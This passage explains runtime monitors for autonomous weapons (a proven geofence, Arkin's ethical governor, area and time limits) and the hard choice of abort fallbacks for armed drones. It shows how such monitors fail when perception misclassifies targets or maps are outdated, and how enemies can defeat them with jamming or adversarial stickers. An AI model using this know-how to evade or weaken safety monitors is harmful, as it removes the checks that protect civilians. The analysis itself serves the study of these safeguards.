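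HACMS produced a runtime monitor supported by a mathematical proof. The monitor was a geofence, a software boundary that overrode any command that would take a helicopter outside its permitted area. Fisher and colleagues report that neither malicious maintenance software nor an infected camera could make the helicopter leave that area.

American companies now build monitors into the software of combat drones that fly alongside crewed jets. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) argues that keeping a system within tested limits makes it more predictable, which helps lawyers to review it. The argument is convincing for limits on speed, height and location. A monitor for distinction would have to detect when the classifier has labelled a bus as a tank. If it could do that reliably from the same image, engineers would use it as the classifier. A monitor with a different sensor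 could catch some mistakes, but Haugh and colleagues caution that it isn't always easy to detect when a system has misinterpreted its surroundings.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's proposal for restraining robots, developed from about 2007, places a component called an ethical governor between the robot's decision to attack and its weapon. The governor checks the proposed attack against lists of prohibitions from the laws of war and obligations from the mission's orders. It permits the attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one order requires it. It then searches for a weapon and aim point that keep expected harm to civilians within a set limit, and blocks the attack if it finds none.

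Arkin's team demonstrated a prototype in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 incident in which an American drone crew in Afghanistan saw about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral but held fire because the rules forbade attacks on cemeteries. In the simulation, the governor also blocked the attack because the target was in a cemetery.

The design's strengths are that it withholds permission to attack by default and that its logic is simple enough for a model checker to verify. It also works well for protecting cemeteries, because they stay in one place and planners can mark them on a map. But the name "ethical governor" overstates what the software does. It applies rules to the data it receives, and its data about people come from the robot's perception software. If that software mistakes a farmer carrying a spade for an armed enemy and detects no civilians, the governor may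 approve the attack. The limit on civilian harm depends on the same software, and someone also has to decide how many civilian deaths to accept for each target.

### Limits on areas, times and targets

Simpler limits are already common in weapons. Planners can set a search area, a time limit and a list of permitted target types. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the area and time that their users intended. If a weapon can't do so, it must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing.

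Area and time limits are the easiest to verify, and they can reduce mistakes without improving the classifier. Suppose 60 civilian vehicles an hour pass through an area, and the classifier mistakes one in 100 for a military vehicle. Over ten minutes, ten vehicles pass, and the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent

Over ten hours, 600 vehicles pass, and the chance of at least one mistake is 99.8 percent. The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent, but even this rough estimate shows how much a short time limit can help.

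A limit on target types depends on the classifier, so it adds little protection when the label is wrong. Area limits depend on accurate maps. The school in Minab was on a target list because the data was out of date. A geofence drawn from the same data could have included the school, and it would then have allowed the attack even if the software had been perfectly verified.

### When a weapon in flight has to abort

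An F-16 can climb and a ground robot can usually stop, but a weapon in flight may have no equally safe fallback. Suppose an attack drone is approaching a truck at 80 kilometres an hour when its monitor detects a person in the way. If the drone can turn with a sideways force equal to its weight, its turning radius is about 50 metres. To miss the truck by ten metres, it has to start turning about 30 metres away, roughly a second and a half before impact. After that, it may be able to keep the warhead from exploding, but it can't avoid a collision.

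If the drone turns away in time, it still has a live warhead and a few minutes of battery. It could return to its launch site, but that might endanger its own crew. It could destroy itself in the air, which would scatter fragments over anyone below. It could disarm and crash in a field, but a child or a farmer might find the warhead later. Asking a person is often the best choice when the radio link works, but jamming may have cut it.

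Some weapons have a fallback built in. Britain's Brimstone missile can search a set area and destroy itself if it finds no target there. Self-destructing may be reasonable over open country, but it is more dangerous over a town. A gun defending a ship can hold fire when the monitor detects a fault, but that may let a missile through.

The enemy can also deliberately trigger the fallback, for example with a burst of jamming or a sticker that sets off an anomaly alarm. Haugh and colleagues list such attacks among the problems that need research. If these attacks often work, the drones' owners may make the monitor less strict, which would increase the danger to civilians.

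Planners therefore have to choose a fallback for each mission before launch, and perhaps a different one for each part of the route. Engineers can prove that the software never rearms the warhead after an abort and always steers for the chosen crash site if the motors and navigation work, but they can't prove that the site will be empty when the drone comes down.
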